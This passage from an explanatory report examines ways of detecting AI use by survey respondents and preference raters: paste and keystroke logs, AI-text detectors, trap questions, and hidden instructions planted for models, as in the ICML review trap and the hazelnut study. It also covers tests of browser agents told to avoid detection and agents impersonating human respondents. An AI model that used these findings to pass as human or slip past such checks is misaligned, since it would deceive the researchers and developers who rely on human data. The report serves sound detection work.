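If raters behave the same way, some may paste in a chatbot's rationale but click a label without thinking. This seems less likely in preference rating, because the rationale has to defend the label, and a rater who asks a chatbot for a rationale will probably take its choice as well. The suspects did answer six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions significantly differently from other participants. For example, they were more comfortable with a drone filming them in their bedroom. The differences could reflect answers chosen by a model, careless clicking or the kind of people who use Mechanical Turk.

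### What disabling pasting did

The EPFL team had found that disabling pasting modestly reduced model use on Prolific. Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, where model use was much more common. Since the paste rules no longer applied, they inspected each response by hand and judged that at least 27.5% of participants had probably used a model. This is far below the earlier 83.7%, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the two figures come from different methods.

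In this group, 29.4% of participants gave responses that were poor in other ways, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation, or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. Also, 13.7% of responses arrived without any keystroke records, which had never happened in the other groups. Xu and Malkin suspect tampering with the page. A developer should treat a missing log as a warning in its own right, though a technical fault may occasionally be the cause.

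Xu and Malkin conclude that researchers should leave pasting enabled and record it. But they don't report a comparable count of low-quality answers for the unrestricted version, so it is hard to say how many the restriction caused. For preference data, I-don't-care answers might even be better than chatbot answers, because a one-word rationale is easier to find and throw out than a fluent paragraph that passes for good work.

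Pages can also block pasting and still record attempts. Rilla and colleagues did this after a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants had copied or pasted on a page with an open question. In the main study, 4.7% tried to copy or paste. They had also added bot checks, so blocking may not explain the whole drop. They still found identical nonsensical answers from several participants who had passed every check.

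### Browser agents

Xu and Malkin found no sign that any participant had used an AI agent, as such tools were not yet widely available. In February 2026 they tested three agents themselves, from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Perplexity, on three versions of the survey. Each agent attempted each version 30 times.

Gemini refused every time. Claude completed the standard survey 17 times and Perplexity 21 times. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude's completions fell to zero and Perplexity's to seven. In all seven, Perplexity chose the option saying it could not guarantee it would avoid AI. Agents tended to complete fewer surveys when told to avoid detection. On the standard survey, Claude then finished three attempts in ten and Perplexity two, compared with nine each when the prompt only supplied an opinion about technology.

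The agents also disclosed AI use far more readily than people did, reporting in 61 of the 63 completed surveys that an AI had helped. Claude used the optional comment box six times, once to say that an AI agent had filled out the survey.

The agents' input looked unusual in the logs. Perplexity's answers registered as pastes, so disabling pasting stopped it completely. Claude's answers appeared without the normal keyboard events, but the page still recorded mouse movements, and that combination itself reveals an agent. A developer could add a polite request and a closing question about AI use at almost no cost, and on this evidence they would stop or expose many agents.

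This may not remain true for long. The tests covered three commercial products with simple prompts, and agents have changed since February. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* uses a tougher design, with custom agents built to evade detection as well as commercial ones. It also includes people whom the researchers verified in person, so it has the known human cases that Xu and Malkin lacked. Its typing test checks for unusually fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes and inhuman patterns of pasting, while allowing for autocomplete.

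### Composing and retyping

Paste rules cannot detect a chatbot's answer that someone types out by hand. Xu and Malkin thought this would be rare because it saves no time, but it becomes more likely when pasting is disabled. Typing rhythm might reveal it, because people who are copying type more steadily and linearly than people who are composing, who stop to think, go back and delete things.

Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, had 69 university students in Korea answer questions in three ways: writing their own answers, paraphrasing ChatGPT's and retyping ChatGPT's word for word. They trained several classifiers on features such as how long each key was held down, the time between keystrokes, and bursts of typing or deletion, then tested them on students whose data was not used in training. The classifiers correctly identified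 94 to 100% of the retyped answers but only 71 to 87% of the paraphrased ones. They also misclassified 5 to 17% of the answers students wrote themselves, usually as paraphrases.

The method's accuracy depends on the questions people are answering. When Roh and colleagues trained classifiers that relied on key timings on easier questions and tested them on harder ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell below 72%. Classifiers based on pauses and revisions were 81 to 87% accurate in the same tests.

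*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for students in India. The best F1 was about 91% for retyped text, and between 76 and 87% for paraphrased text depending on the classifier. Performance became erratic when the researchers trained on one collection of typing data and tested on another, and one classifier's F1 fell to 54%. A developer would face the same difficulty with raters who use different keyboards and languages and work on different tasks.

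Rationales are probably too short for this in any case. The classifiers that did best on retyped text used 1,000 keystrokes at a time, and the students in Korea wrote 100 to 120 words per answer. NVIDIA asked its raters for 10 to 50 words, which is perhaps 60 to 300 keystrokes. A developer could pool a rater's typing over many items, but the result would then describe the rater in general, and someone who copied only occasionally might go undetected.

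Typing rhythm is already used where a person reviews the result. According to *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, 2025), the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, analyzes keystrokes and mouse data for signs of copied typing and passes them to human proctors. *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty* (Ferlazzo, 2026) reports that Rajesh Kumar, who worked on both student studies, does not think the method is ready to decide misconduct cases by itself and wants it tested outside the laboratory first.

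Logs of keystrokes and pasted text can also expose personal information. Mehta and colleagues cite work showing that 100 key presses can be enough to pick one person out of 1,000. A log of pasted text may contain whatever was on the clipboard, including a private message pasted by mistake. The law restricts some of this recording, and raters should know about it beforehand in any case. Telling them may also discourage cheating. Roh and colleagues describe an experiment in a programming course in which keystroke logging reduced students' temptation to plagiarize and slightly reduced plagiarism itself, though it made some of them anxious.

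### When the rater only clicks

Most of this evidence comes from typed answers. A developer can apply the paste rules with little change if raters have to write a rationale, but if raters only choose between two answers, there is nothing to paste and no typing rhythm to analyze.

Copying text out of the page is then the best remaining sign of language model use. It is suspicious when a rater copies both answers in full on item after item in a task that asks only for a choice, though the rater may have a good reason, such as testing code. Window changes can also still be recorded, but they were a poor guide even in the drone survey, which didn't require anyone to look things up.

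Prolific sells a check that combines more than 15 such behaviors. In the company's own testing, it had 98.7% precision and a false positive rate of 0.6%, according to Prolific's *Authenticity checks*. But if 8% of participants used a model, that false positive rate would keep precision below 94% even if the check caught every one of them. More importantly for preference data, Prolific warns in *Introducing authenticity checks* that the check works only on free-text questions and unfairly flags people when the task requires outside sources. A separate check for agents and bots covers every question type, so it could apply to clicked labels, but it is not designed to catch a person who asks a chatbot and then clicks the answer.

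Response times can still be recorded too. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) logged 21 people as they each made 100 judgments in each of two preference datasets, and the logging added no time to the task. The median judgment took 47 or 48 seconds. A rater who takes five seconds over two long answers probably hasn't read them, but a normal time is little evidence that the rater did the work, since a chatbot can compare two answers well within 48 seconds. *PERSONAJUDGE* left out idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, which makes sense for measuring effort. A developer looking for model use should keep them, because a rater working in another window looks idle on the task page.

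A more ambitious option is to record how raters read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the prompt and both answers so that people had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. They paid 300 Prolific participants $3 each to judge ten pairs, using 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's early helpfulness data. The page recorded which words each person uncovered, for how long and in what order. Participants reread something in 54% of the comparisons, most often the answer they then chose. Those who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers.

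The study did not test for model use, but its findings show how hard it would be to set a threshold for how much a rater must read. Honest raters spent a measurable amount of time on only 55% of the words in the answers, and often made up their minds before the end, particularly about the answer they rejected. Skipping more was not associated with more disagreement. A developer could reasonably question a label from someone who uncovered almost nothing, as de Langis and colleagues did when they dropped the 1.9% of trials in which people had read less than a tenth of the words. For other labels, the record can show that a rater read both answers, but not whether the choice was the rater's own.

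Reading through a small moving window is also slow. Of the 68 people who gave feedback on a pilot version, 20 mentioned the mouse tracking, and seven of those complained, mainly about speed. De Langis and colleagues recommend paying raters more to make up for it. The design would exclude people who can't use a mouse, unless the developer gave them another way to read the text.

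## AI-text detectors on raters' explanations: verdicts on one person and estimates for a whole dataset

AI-text detectors work from the text of a rater's rationale alone, so a developer can use them even when a rater retypes a chatbot's explanation by hand or a vendor delivers preference data without page logs. They can be used to judge whether one rater used a model or to estimate how much of a dataset came from a model, and the estimate is easier to get right. They can't be used on labels that come without a rationale.

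### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads it and gives the probability of each word, given the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here n is the number of words and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity counts as a sign of AI. GPTZero also measures burstiness, or how much predictability varies within a text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that compared it with two other commercial detectors in June 2026. Some newer methods compare the probabilities that different language models give to the same words.

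Other detectors, like the one the EPFL team built for summaries, are classifiers trained on human and AI texts. Pangram is another, and its makers also search for human texts that the classifier labels as AI and add them to the training data.

Either kind produces a score, and lowering the threshold for calling a text AI catches more model-written text but also flags more honest writers.

Rationales are difficult for both kinds, partly because they are short (10 to 50 words at NVIDIA). If the predictability of each word varied independently, an average over 25 words would be about four and a half times noisier than one over 500. Rationales are also formulaic, and a sentence like "Response 1 is better because it answers the question correctly" is predictable whoever writes it. Many raters write in a second language, and some tidy their English with software. In *From Social Media to Survey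 Data*, a presentation on fraud checks at the survey organization NORC, Lerner warns that a high score only means a text is unusual for a human. Writing aids, translation tools or a quirky style can all cause a high score.

### Tests on short answers

Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, called detectors "completely unusable". They took ten explanations, each 47 to 76 words long, that people had written for a choice in an earlier experiment, such as whether to buy a car from a robot salesman at a suspiciously low price. They then had ChatGPT write ten matching explanations, disguised them with a paraphrasing tool, and gave all 20 texts to seven detectors. The detectors got all 70 verdicts on the AI texts wrong, and they wrongly flagged human texts in 7 of 65 verdicts. They did little better on ChatGPT's original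 texts, with only 7 of 70 verdicts right. Forty-two students recognized 73% of the AI texts but wrongly flagged 21% of the human ones. This was a small test of tools from June 2023, so it is weak evidence about current detectors.

Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026) reported far more encouraging results in *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models*. They asked three open questions in a German survey on same-gender partnerships, which 1,512 people took through Facebook, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answer each question 800 times. They then trained a classifier for each question. The classifiers caught 97 to 100% of Gemini's answers, and 97 to 99% of the answers they flagged were Gemini's. Half of each test set came from Gemini, so these figures imply that the classifiers wrongly flagged roughly 1 to 3% of the human answers.

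These results don't really conflict, because Lebrun and colleagues tried general tools on unfamiliar text, while Höhne and colleagues tested each classifier on the same question and model it was trained on. One of the words most likely to get an answer classified as AI was "is", a casual spelling of the German "ist" that Gemini used when imitating ordinary speakers. A different model or prompt might not produce it. Xu and Malkin add that this approach needs longer narrative answers and training for every question.

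Raters always answer the same question, why they preferred one response, so a developer could perhaps train one classifier on rationales for many different comparisons instead of training a new one for each comparison. NORC built its survey detector in a similar way, by asking members of its panel and several language models the same range of questions, and reports more than 99% precision and recall.

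The detector test on text closest to preference rationales is in *Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance* (Bhushan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025). College students working as tutors read about a pupil, proposed the best response and justified it. Two researchers labeled 1,635 of their answers as human, AI or uncertain. On the test set, GPTZero's verdict matched the label for 91% of the answers labeled AI but only 70% of those labeled human. A version of GPT-4o trained on the researchers' labels matched 92% and 88%, and a simple classifier based on features such as sentence length and punctuation matched 93% and 82%.

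Nobody knows which of those answers a language model wrote. The researchers labeled them using signs such as bullet points, misspellings and stray quotation marks, and agreed with each other only moderately. The two classifiers trained on these labels had an advantage over GPTZero because they could learn the researchers' labeling habits, and some of the verdicts counted as GPTZero's mistakes may have been correct. Still, a false positive rate anywhere near 30% would rule out using GPTZero to accuse people.

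For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected human writing from before 2020 and had four language models produce matching versions, so they knew the origin of every text. The table shows their results for the shortest kinds of text, Amazon reviews (about 80 words on average) and restaurant reviews. The last column gives the worst result for any of the four models.

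| Detector | Amazon reviews wrongly flagged | Restaurant reviews wrongly flagged | AI reviews missed, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 30.6% | 51.8% | 51.0% |

The commercial detectors have clearly improved since 2023. Pangram cost half as much per AI passage caught as Originality.ai, and almost a third as much as GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram remained largely accurate on texts under 50 words, the length of most rationales, but they consider the other two unsuitable for texts that short.

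The figures in the table are a best case, however, because Jabarian and Imas chose, for each detector and genre, the threshold that worked best on the texts they were testing. Pangram's best threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A developer who doesn't know which rationales are human can't tune a detector this way.

Asking a chatbot to imitate a human writer can also make its text harder to detect. Epoch AI gave three models five passages by a particular author and asked for something new in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, although all three detectors caught nearly everything the models wrote from a basic prompt. These passages were about 500 words long, at least ten times the length of an NVIDIA rationale.

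### Judging a rater by many answers

A rater may write hundreds of rationales, so a developer could look for patterns across them. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tried this in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, using three surveys from before 2020. They had models write answers from scratch, polish people's own answers, or impersonate a particular respondent throughout the survey. For the impersonations, an agent received a description of the person's style, spelling, mood and usual answer length.

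They scored six existing detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5. For answers written from scratch, the best detector on each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93. For impersonations, the best detector in each setting averaged only 0.61. It caught 12% of the impersonators when the threshold was set to flag 5% of honest respondents.

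Wang and colleagues then built a simple detector that ignores word choice and measures a respondent's shortest answer, how much the answers vary in length, how closely they stick to the question, and how many questions the person answered. People skip questions and sometimes write two words, while the agents answered nearly every question at a steady length. The detector compares each respondent with five known humans and uses whichever measure looks most suspicious. It raised the average AUROC to 0.75 and caught 28% of impersonators at the same false positive rate.

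This is a real improvement but not enough to justify an accusation. If 100 of 1,000 raters were impersonators, the detector would flag about 28 of them and 45 honest raters. Some of the measures would also be weaker on preference tasks, because raters usually can't skip the rationale and a word limit like NVIDIA's makes everyone's answers similar in length.

If a text detector had an independent 2% chance of falsely flagging each honest rationale, a rater who wrote 100 of them would have an 87% chance of at least one false flag, so one flag means very little. Several flags are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the chances aren't really independent. Whatever made one honest rationale look like AI is probably in the rater's next one too, so a rater with an unusual style could collect many false flags.

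### Raters who write in a second language

The best-known evidence of this is a 2023 study in which seven popular detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, attributes the errors to low perplexity, since people with a limited vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them than of the originals.

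Newer detectors vary widely in how often they flag human writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, measuring false positives on texts from before the spread of ChatGPT. Four methods based on simple word statistics flagged nearly all of these texts. Binoculars, which compares two language models' probabilities, flagged almost none, and three other recent methods flagged less than 1%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged 88%.

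A low false positive rate doesn't show that a detector works, since one that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. Binoculars was mediocre at recognizing AI answers in the survey benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.68 or 0.69 on answers written from scratch. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so their false positive rates alone don't measure bias. They did show that style affects these rates. After a native speaker edited the same manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while that of MAGE, another classifier, fell from 17% to 8%.

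These manuscripts had a median length of 950 words, and detectors may do worse on shorter texts. According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Rationales of the kind NVIDIA collected are all shorter than that.

Chambers and Kelley tested whether a 2019 detector flags autistic writers' posts at a different rate. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums on Reddit and 1.5% from general ones, and the gap remained when they cut every post to 300 words. The difference is small, and they had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. The detector also flagged shorter posts more often.

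The commercial detectors' low false positive rates may not hold for raters in 77 countries. Epoch AI's human texts came from well-known writers, and Jabarian and Imas sorted theirs by genre rather than by the writer's first language. A developer should test a detector on its own raters' rationales, separately for each language background, before letting it affect anyone's pay.

### What a flag is worth

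Suppose models wrote 100 of 1,000 rationales, and a detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. It would flag 80 of the model-written rationales and 18 of the 900 human-written ones, so 82% of its 98 flags would be correct.

At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector flags 90 human rationales along with the same 80 from models. Only 47% of the 170 flags are correct, so an accused rater is more likely to be innocent than guilty. A quarter of the flags would be correct at GPTZero's rates on the tutors' answers, and about 94% at Pangram's worst rates on short reviews, if Pangram's tuned thresholds worked as well on rationales.

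The share of correct flags also falls as model use becomes rarer. If models wrote only 20 of the 1,000 rationales, the detector with the 2% false positive rate would correctly flag 16 of them and wrongly flag about 20 written by people. A developer that successfully discourages model use therefore has more reason to doubt the remaining flags.

Detector flags are still useful for deciding whose page logs to check, since pasting and text style are fairly separate kinds of evidence. But a flag is a poor reason to dismiss a rater, and OpenAI has told reviewers of its raters' work not to use detectors at all.

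### Polished explanations and copied choices

A rater might choose an answer, write a clumsy reason for it and ask a chatbot to fix the English. Detectors perform poorly on such text. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, models polished people's survey answers without changing their meaning, and the best detector on each survey had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.74. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that detectors trained on purely human and purely AI texts transfer poorly to mixed ones. Xu and Malkin didn't try to separate polished answers from generated ones, because they considered the two indistinguishable.

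If a rater chooses a response personally but polishes the explanation with a language model, the preference label is fine, but a detector may flag the explanation. The detector will probably not flag a rater who copies a chatbot's verdict and explains it in their own words.

But even light editing by a model can change a text's meaning and voice, according to evidence cited by Velutharambath and colleagues. This matters if the developer trains on the explanations as well as the labels. Telling raters that rough notes are welcome would give them less reason to polish their explanations, and it costs nothing.

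### Estimating the share in a dataset

A developer can estimate how many rationales came from models without knowing which ones. False flags make a detector's verdict on any one rationale unreliable, but their number is predictable in a large dataset, so the developer can subtract that number from the total flagged.

Let s be the true share of model-written rationales, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The detector flags a share d of the model-written rationales and a share f of the rest, so the total flagged share is:

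flagged share = s × d + (1 − s) × f = f + s × (d − f)

Solving for s gives the correction:

s = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

In the example with a 2% false positive rate, the detector flagged 9.8% of the rationales. Nearly one flag in five was wrong, but the formula still gives the correct estimate, (9.8 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 10%. With a false positive rate of 10%, most flags are wrong, and the estimate is again (17 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 10%.

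If the detector's error rates are known, chance alone gives an estimate from 1,000 rationales a 95% interval of about 7.6% to 12.4%. With 120,000 rationales, roughly the number of ratings NVIDIA collected, the interval narrows to about 0.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

The bigger danger is getting the error rates wrong, because collecting more data narrows the margin of error without correcting the bias. If the real false positive rate is 5% but the developer assumes 2%, the detector flags 12.5% of the rationales and the estimate comes out at 13.5% instead of the true 10%. If no one had used a model, the estimate would still be almost 4%.

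A detector's false positive rate can vary widely between tasks. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked GPT-3.5 to judge whether survey answers came from AI. On four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it wrongly flagged between 1.2% and 13.9% of the answers. It flagged 18.2% in a Prolific survey from 2024. If it caught 80% of AI-written answers, the lowest false positive rate would imply that models wrote 22% of the Prolific answers, and the highest would imply 6%. GPT-4, a stronger model, did much worse, wrongly flagging about 42% of answers on average.

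The 35% estimate for Prolific by Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL is better supported, because their human reference texts were summaries from the same task. But they estimated their classifier's error rates from its training data, and the rates may be higher for new workers.

A developer could measure the false positive rate directly by having some raters write rationales under supervision. Five hundred rationales might be too few for a precise estimate. If the detector flagged ten of them, the measured rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%. If the detector then flagged 9.8% of the rationales in the whole dataset, the share written by models would be between 8% and 11%, even before allowing for error in the detection rate. That would be precise enough to decide whether to spend more on the problem. The detection rate is harder to measure because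 the developer has to guess which models raters use and how they prompt them.

Comparing two batches avoids much of the difficulty. If the same detector flags 9.8% of one vendor's rationales and 17.6% of another's, their true shares differ by 7.8 / (80 − 2), or ten percentage points. An error in the assumed false positive rate affects both batches equally and mostly cancels out. This works only if the raters and tasks are similar. Otherwise, a vendor that employs more second-language writers could appear to have more model use.

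### Estimating from word frequencies

In 2024, Liang and colleagues used a mixture model, which gives no individual verdicts, to estimate how much of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences came from language models. The method measures how often particular words appear in two reference collections, one written by people and one by models. It then finds the mix of the two that best matches the word frequencies in the texts being studied.

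Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "nuanced" appears in 1% of human rationales, 11% of model-written ones and 2% of those in a new dataset. The correction formula then puts the model-written share of the dataset at (2 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 10%. The word's frequency across thousands of rationales helps estimate that share, even though seeing it in one rationale would prove almost nothing about the author.

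The full method combines many words. If P(x) is the probability of the words in rationale x under the human reference and Q(x) their probability under the model reference, the estimated share is the value of s that maximizes this sum over all the rationales:

Σ log[(1 − s) × P(x) + s × Q(x)]

Short texts are less of an obstacle for this method, because it needs many rationales rather than long ones. Its weak point is the reference collections. Human peer reviews would be a poor reference because rationales use different words, and the model-written reference texts have to come from the chatbots and prompts that raters use.

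Old human texts can also mislead, because people have begun to use words that chatbots favor, such as "delve", according to a study cited by Xu and Malkin. A developer who compared today's raters with people writing in 2021 would mistake some of that change for copying from chatbots. New rationales written under supervision would make a better reference, and developers could collect them in the same sessions they use to measure a detector's false positive rate.

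## Trap questions and hidden instructions: a Max Planck study and an audit of 13 survey companies

Trap questions, which a person and a language model should answer differently, can work even when raters only click a label. The four main kinds are instructions to pick a particular answer, tasks that are easy for people but hard for models, tasks that are easy for models but hard for people, and instructions hidden in text that only a machine reads. Each kind relies on an assumption about how models behave, and those assumptions have become less reliable as models have improved.

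### What the visible traps assume

The most familiar trap is the attention check, which might tell participants to select "strongly agree". It is meant to catch people who aren't reading the questions, such as a bored person clicking at random, but language models are good at following instructions, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out. Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

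Tasks that are hard for models rely on models having weaknesses that people don't share. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Rilla and colleagues altered the picture so that one line was shorter, and models still answered that the lines were equal, apparently because they recognized the illusion. *Brief Commentary*, a preprint on detecting AI agents, recommends basing such "cognitive traps" on the limits of models that read screenshots. These limits may not last. Rilla and colleagues note that current models can already solve the tests that another team proposed in 2024.

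A task that is hard for people avoids this problem, since better models should do it even more easily. Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek favor this approach in *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities* (2026). One version is the "reverse shibboleth", a question that few people can answer but a model probably can. It works only if the model answers correctly, but a model can pretend not to know or say that it isn't sure. The dinner-guest and red-ball questions in the drone survey were a gentler variant that relied on models' habits rather than their knowledge.

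Prolific compared several checks in February 2026. It gave one survey to 125 of its most highly rated participants and had five AI agents take it 25 times each. The table also includes reCAPTCHA v3, a Google service that scores each visitor from 0 to 1 based on current behavior and past activity, without setting a puzzle.

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
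| Consistency between paired questions | 30% | 15% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |
| Visual illusions and a similar task | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA v3, cutoff 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Prolific's own agent check | 100% | 0% |

If 100 of 1,000 raters were agents, the attention checks would flag 32 agents and 126 people. The visual tasks would catch all 100 agents but also flag 261 people.

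The reverse shibboleths did badly because the expected human answer was "I don't know", which several agents gave more often than people did. Other questions of this kind have worked much better, so how a question is written evidently matters more than which kind of trap it is. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, fewer than 2% of verified people failed a multi-part version, compared with more than 40% of commercial agents given simple instructions.

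### Instructions that people can't see

A developer can hide an instruction on the task page by setting it in tiny, pale type or placing it beyond the edge of the window. A program that reads the page's code will pick it up, but people don't notice it. The instruction is to do something odd but harmless, such as mention a particular word. The trap works only if the model reads the hidden text and follows it.

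Both assumptions were fairly safe in ChatGPT's early years. Wang, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) reported in *Safeguarding Crowdsourcing Surveys* that hidden instructions were more than 98% effective at detecting model-written survey answers across question types. But attackers use the same trick to hijack AI agents, so developers have a good reason to train models to ignore it. Rilla and colleagues say that agents are getting better at recognizing such instructions, and that most advanced systems filter out text with suspicious formatting. An agent that works from screenshots may never receive the hidden text.

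The largest recent test involved experts who had promised not to use AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has researchers judge each other's papers and explain their verdicts, which is similar to rating with a rationale. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes how the organizers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF for any model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a given pair is below one in ten billion, so a reviewer would almost never use both by coincidence.

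The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. This count is a minimum. ICML concedes that the trap is easy to avoid, that people knew about it for almost the whole review period, and that it may catch only reviewers who gave a model the PDF and pasted its output straight into the form. A reviewer who read the output first might have noticed a strange phrase and removed it.

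The organizers deleted the offending reviews and rejected just under 500 papers over violations of the policy, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Atito, a critic quoted in the article, argues that such traps blame reviewers for much bigger problems with peer review. Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it. The penalties were easier to defend than penalties based on a text detector would have been, because the evidence against individuals was strong.

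### Sixteen people and hazelnut ice cream

Rilla and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began using traps after the Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted. Some answers were long summaries of the instructions, and at least one included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

In the main study of about 1,000 participants, the team blocked pasting and added two kinds of CAPTCHA and a hidden instruction for language models to say that their favorite ice cream flavor was hazelnut. Sixteen participants (1.6%) included "hazelnut" in their answers.

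The CAPTCHAs mostly flagged different people than the hidden instruction did. Two checkpoints with the "I'm not a robot" box stopped only 0.2% of participants. On reCAPTCHA v3, 2.7% scored below 0.7, a cutoff the team had chosen after the pilot, but only two of the 16 hazelnut participants were among them. Together, the hidden instruction and the low scores flagged about 41 people. If the two checks had been unrelated, both would still have flagged two or more of the same people about 7% of the time.

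One likely explanation is that the checks detect different things. Somebody who uses an AI extension in their ordinary browser has a normal browsing history, so reCAPTCHA may give them a good score even if the extension reads the hidden text. The agents in Prolific's test averaged 0.69, just below the cutoff, so the cutoff may also have been too lenient.

The few participants who gave identical nonsensical answers had not followed the hidden instruction, had received perfect reCAPTCHA scores and had not tried to copy or paste. Rilla and colleagues take this as a sign that their defenses were insufficient. The matching answers could have come from a language model, but also from people sharing answers or from one person with several accounts.

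Nobody knows which participants used a model, so the study can't establish a detection or false positive rate for any of these checks. Rilla and colleagues offer the study only as an illustration. Some of the 16 may have been honest, because a browser's reader mode or an extension can make hidden text visible, and a puzzled participant might follow its instructions.

### Prolific's audit

Prolific then funded a much larger comparison. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes it as covering 13 companies. The audit's checker flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, and about 16% of 400 responses from the other, Mechanical Turk. The preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, counts 13 samples from ten platforms, so some platforms supplied more than one.

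The checker, listed in the last row of the table, looks for signs of automation in the participant's browser rather than in the answers. In testing, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the audit, told Retraction Watch that the result gave the team a lot of confidence in the checker.

No errors in 124 attempts is a good result, but it doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance that all 124 people pass is:

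(1 − f)¹²⁴

A checker that wrongly flagged 2.4% of people would still have a 5% chance of passing the test, so by the usual standard the test rules out only rates above about 2.4%. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% would pass 29% of the time. It would also flag about 48 of 4,800 honest participants, enough to account for every flag at the 12 companies. The audit is therefore compatible with there being no agents outside Mechanical Turk.

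False flags explain the Mechanical Turk result much less well. A false-flag rate of 2.4% would produce about ten flags there, but the checker produced about 64. This assumes the rate is the same on both platforms, but the people in the test were Prolific's most reliable participants, and Mechanical Turk workers may be more likely to use browser tools that look like automation.

The detection rate of 125 out of 125 is less certain than it looks, because the test used only five agents, each of which took the survey 25 times. Repeated runs of the same five agents provide little evidence about whether a sixth would be caught. If the five were a random sample of the agents people might use, catching all of them would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%. Prolific also built the only agent in the test that was designed to evade detection.

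Gordon and colleagues also argue that agents are rare because the flagged participants gave inconsistent answers and understood little, whereas three real chatbots did better than people on nearly all the quality measures. They concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. This seems right, but a capable agent that the checker missed would not be among the flagged responses.

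The audit also found people using language models to help with their answers, particularly on open-ended or difficult questions, at rates similar to those in earlier studies with no measures to prevent it. This is the most important finding for preference data, but the headline figure leaves it out. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that fewer than 1% of its raters were agents while many more were pasting in rationales from a chatbot.

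### An audit with people in the room

University researchers avoided some of these problems in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* by having 211 people take their survey in person. They tried 12 tests and kept the five that many commercial agents failed but few of these people did. These were typing patterns, the multi-part reverse shibboleth, reCAPTCHA v3, and two hidden instructions, one attached to a multiple-choice question and one to a written answer.

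Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The share was 6% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed to new customers at the end of July 2026. Prolific's share did not differ significantly from the in-person share.

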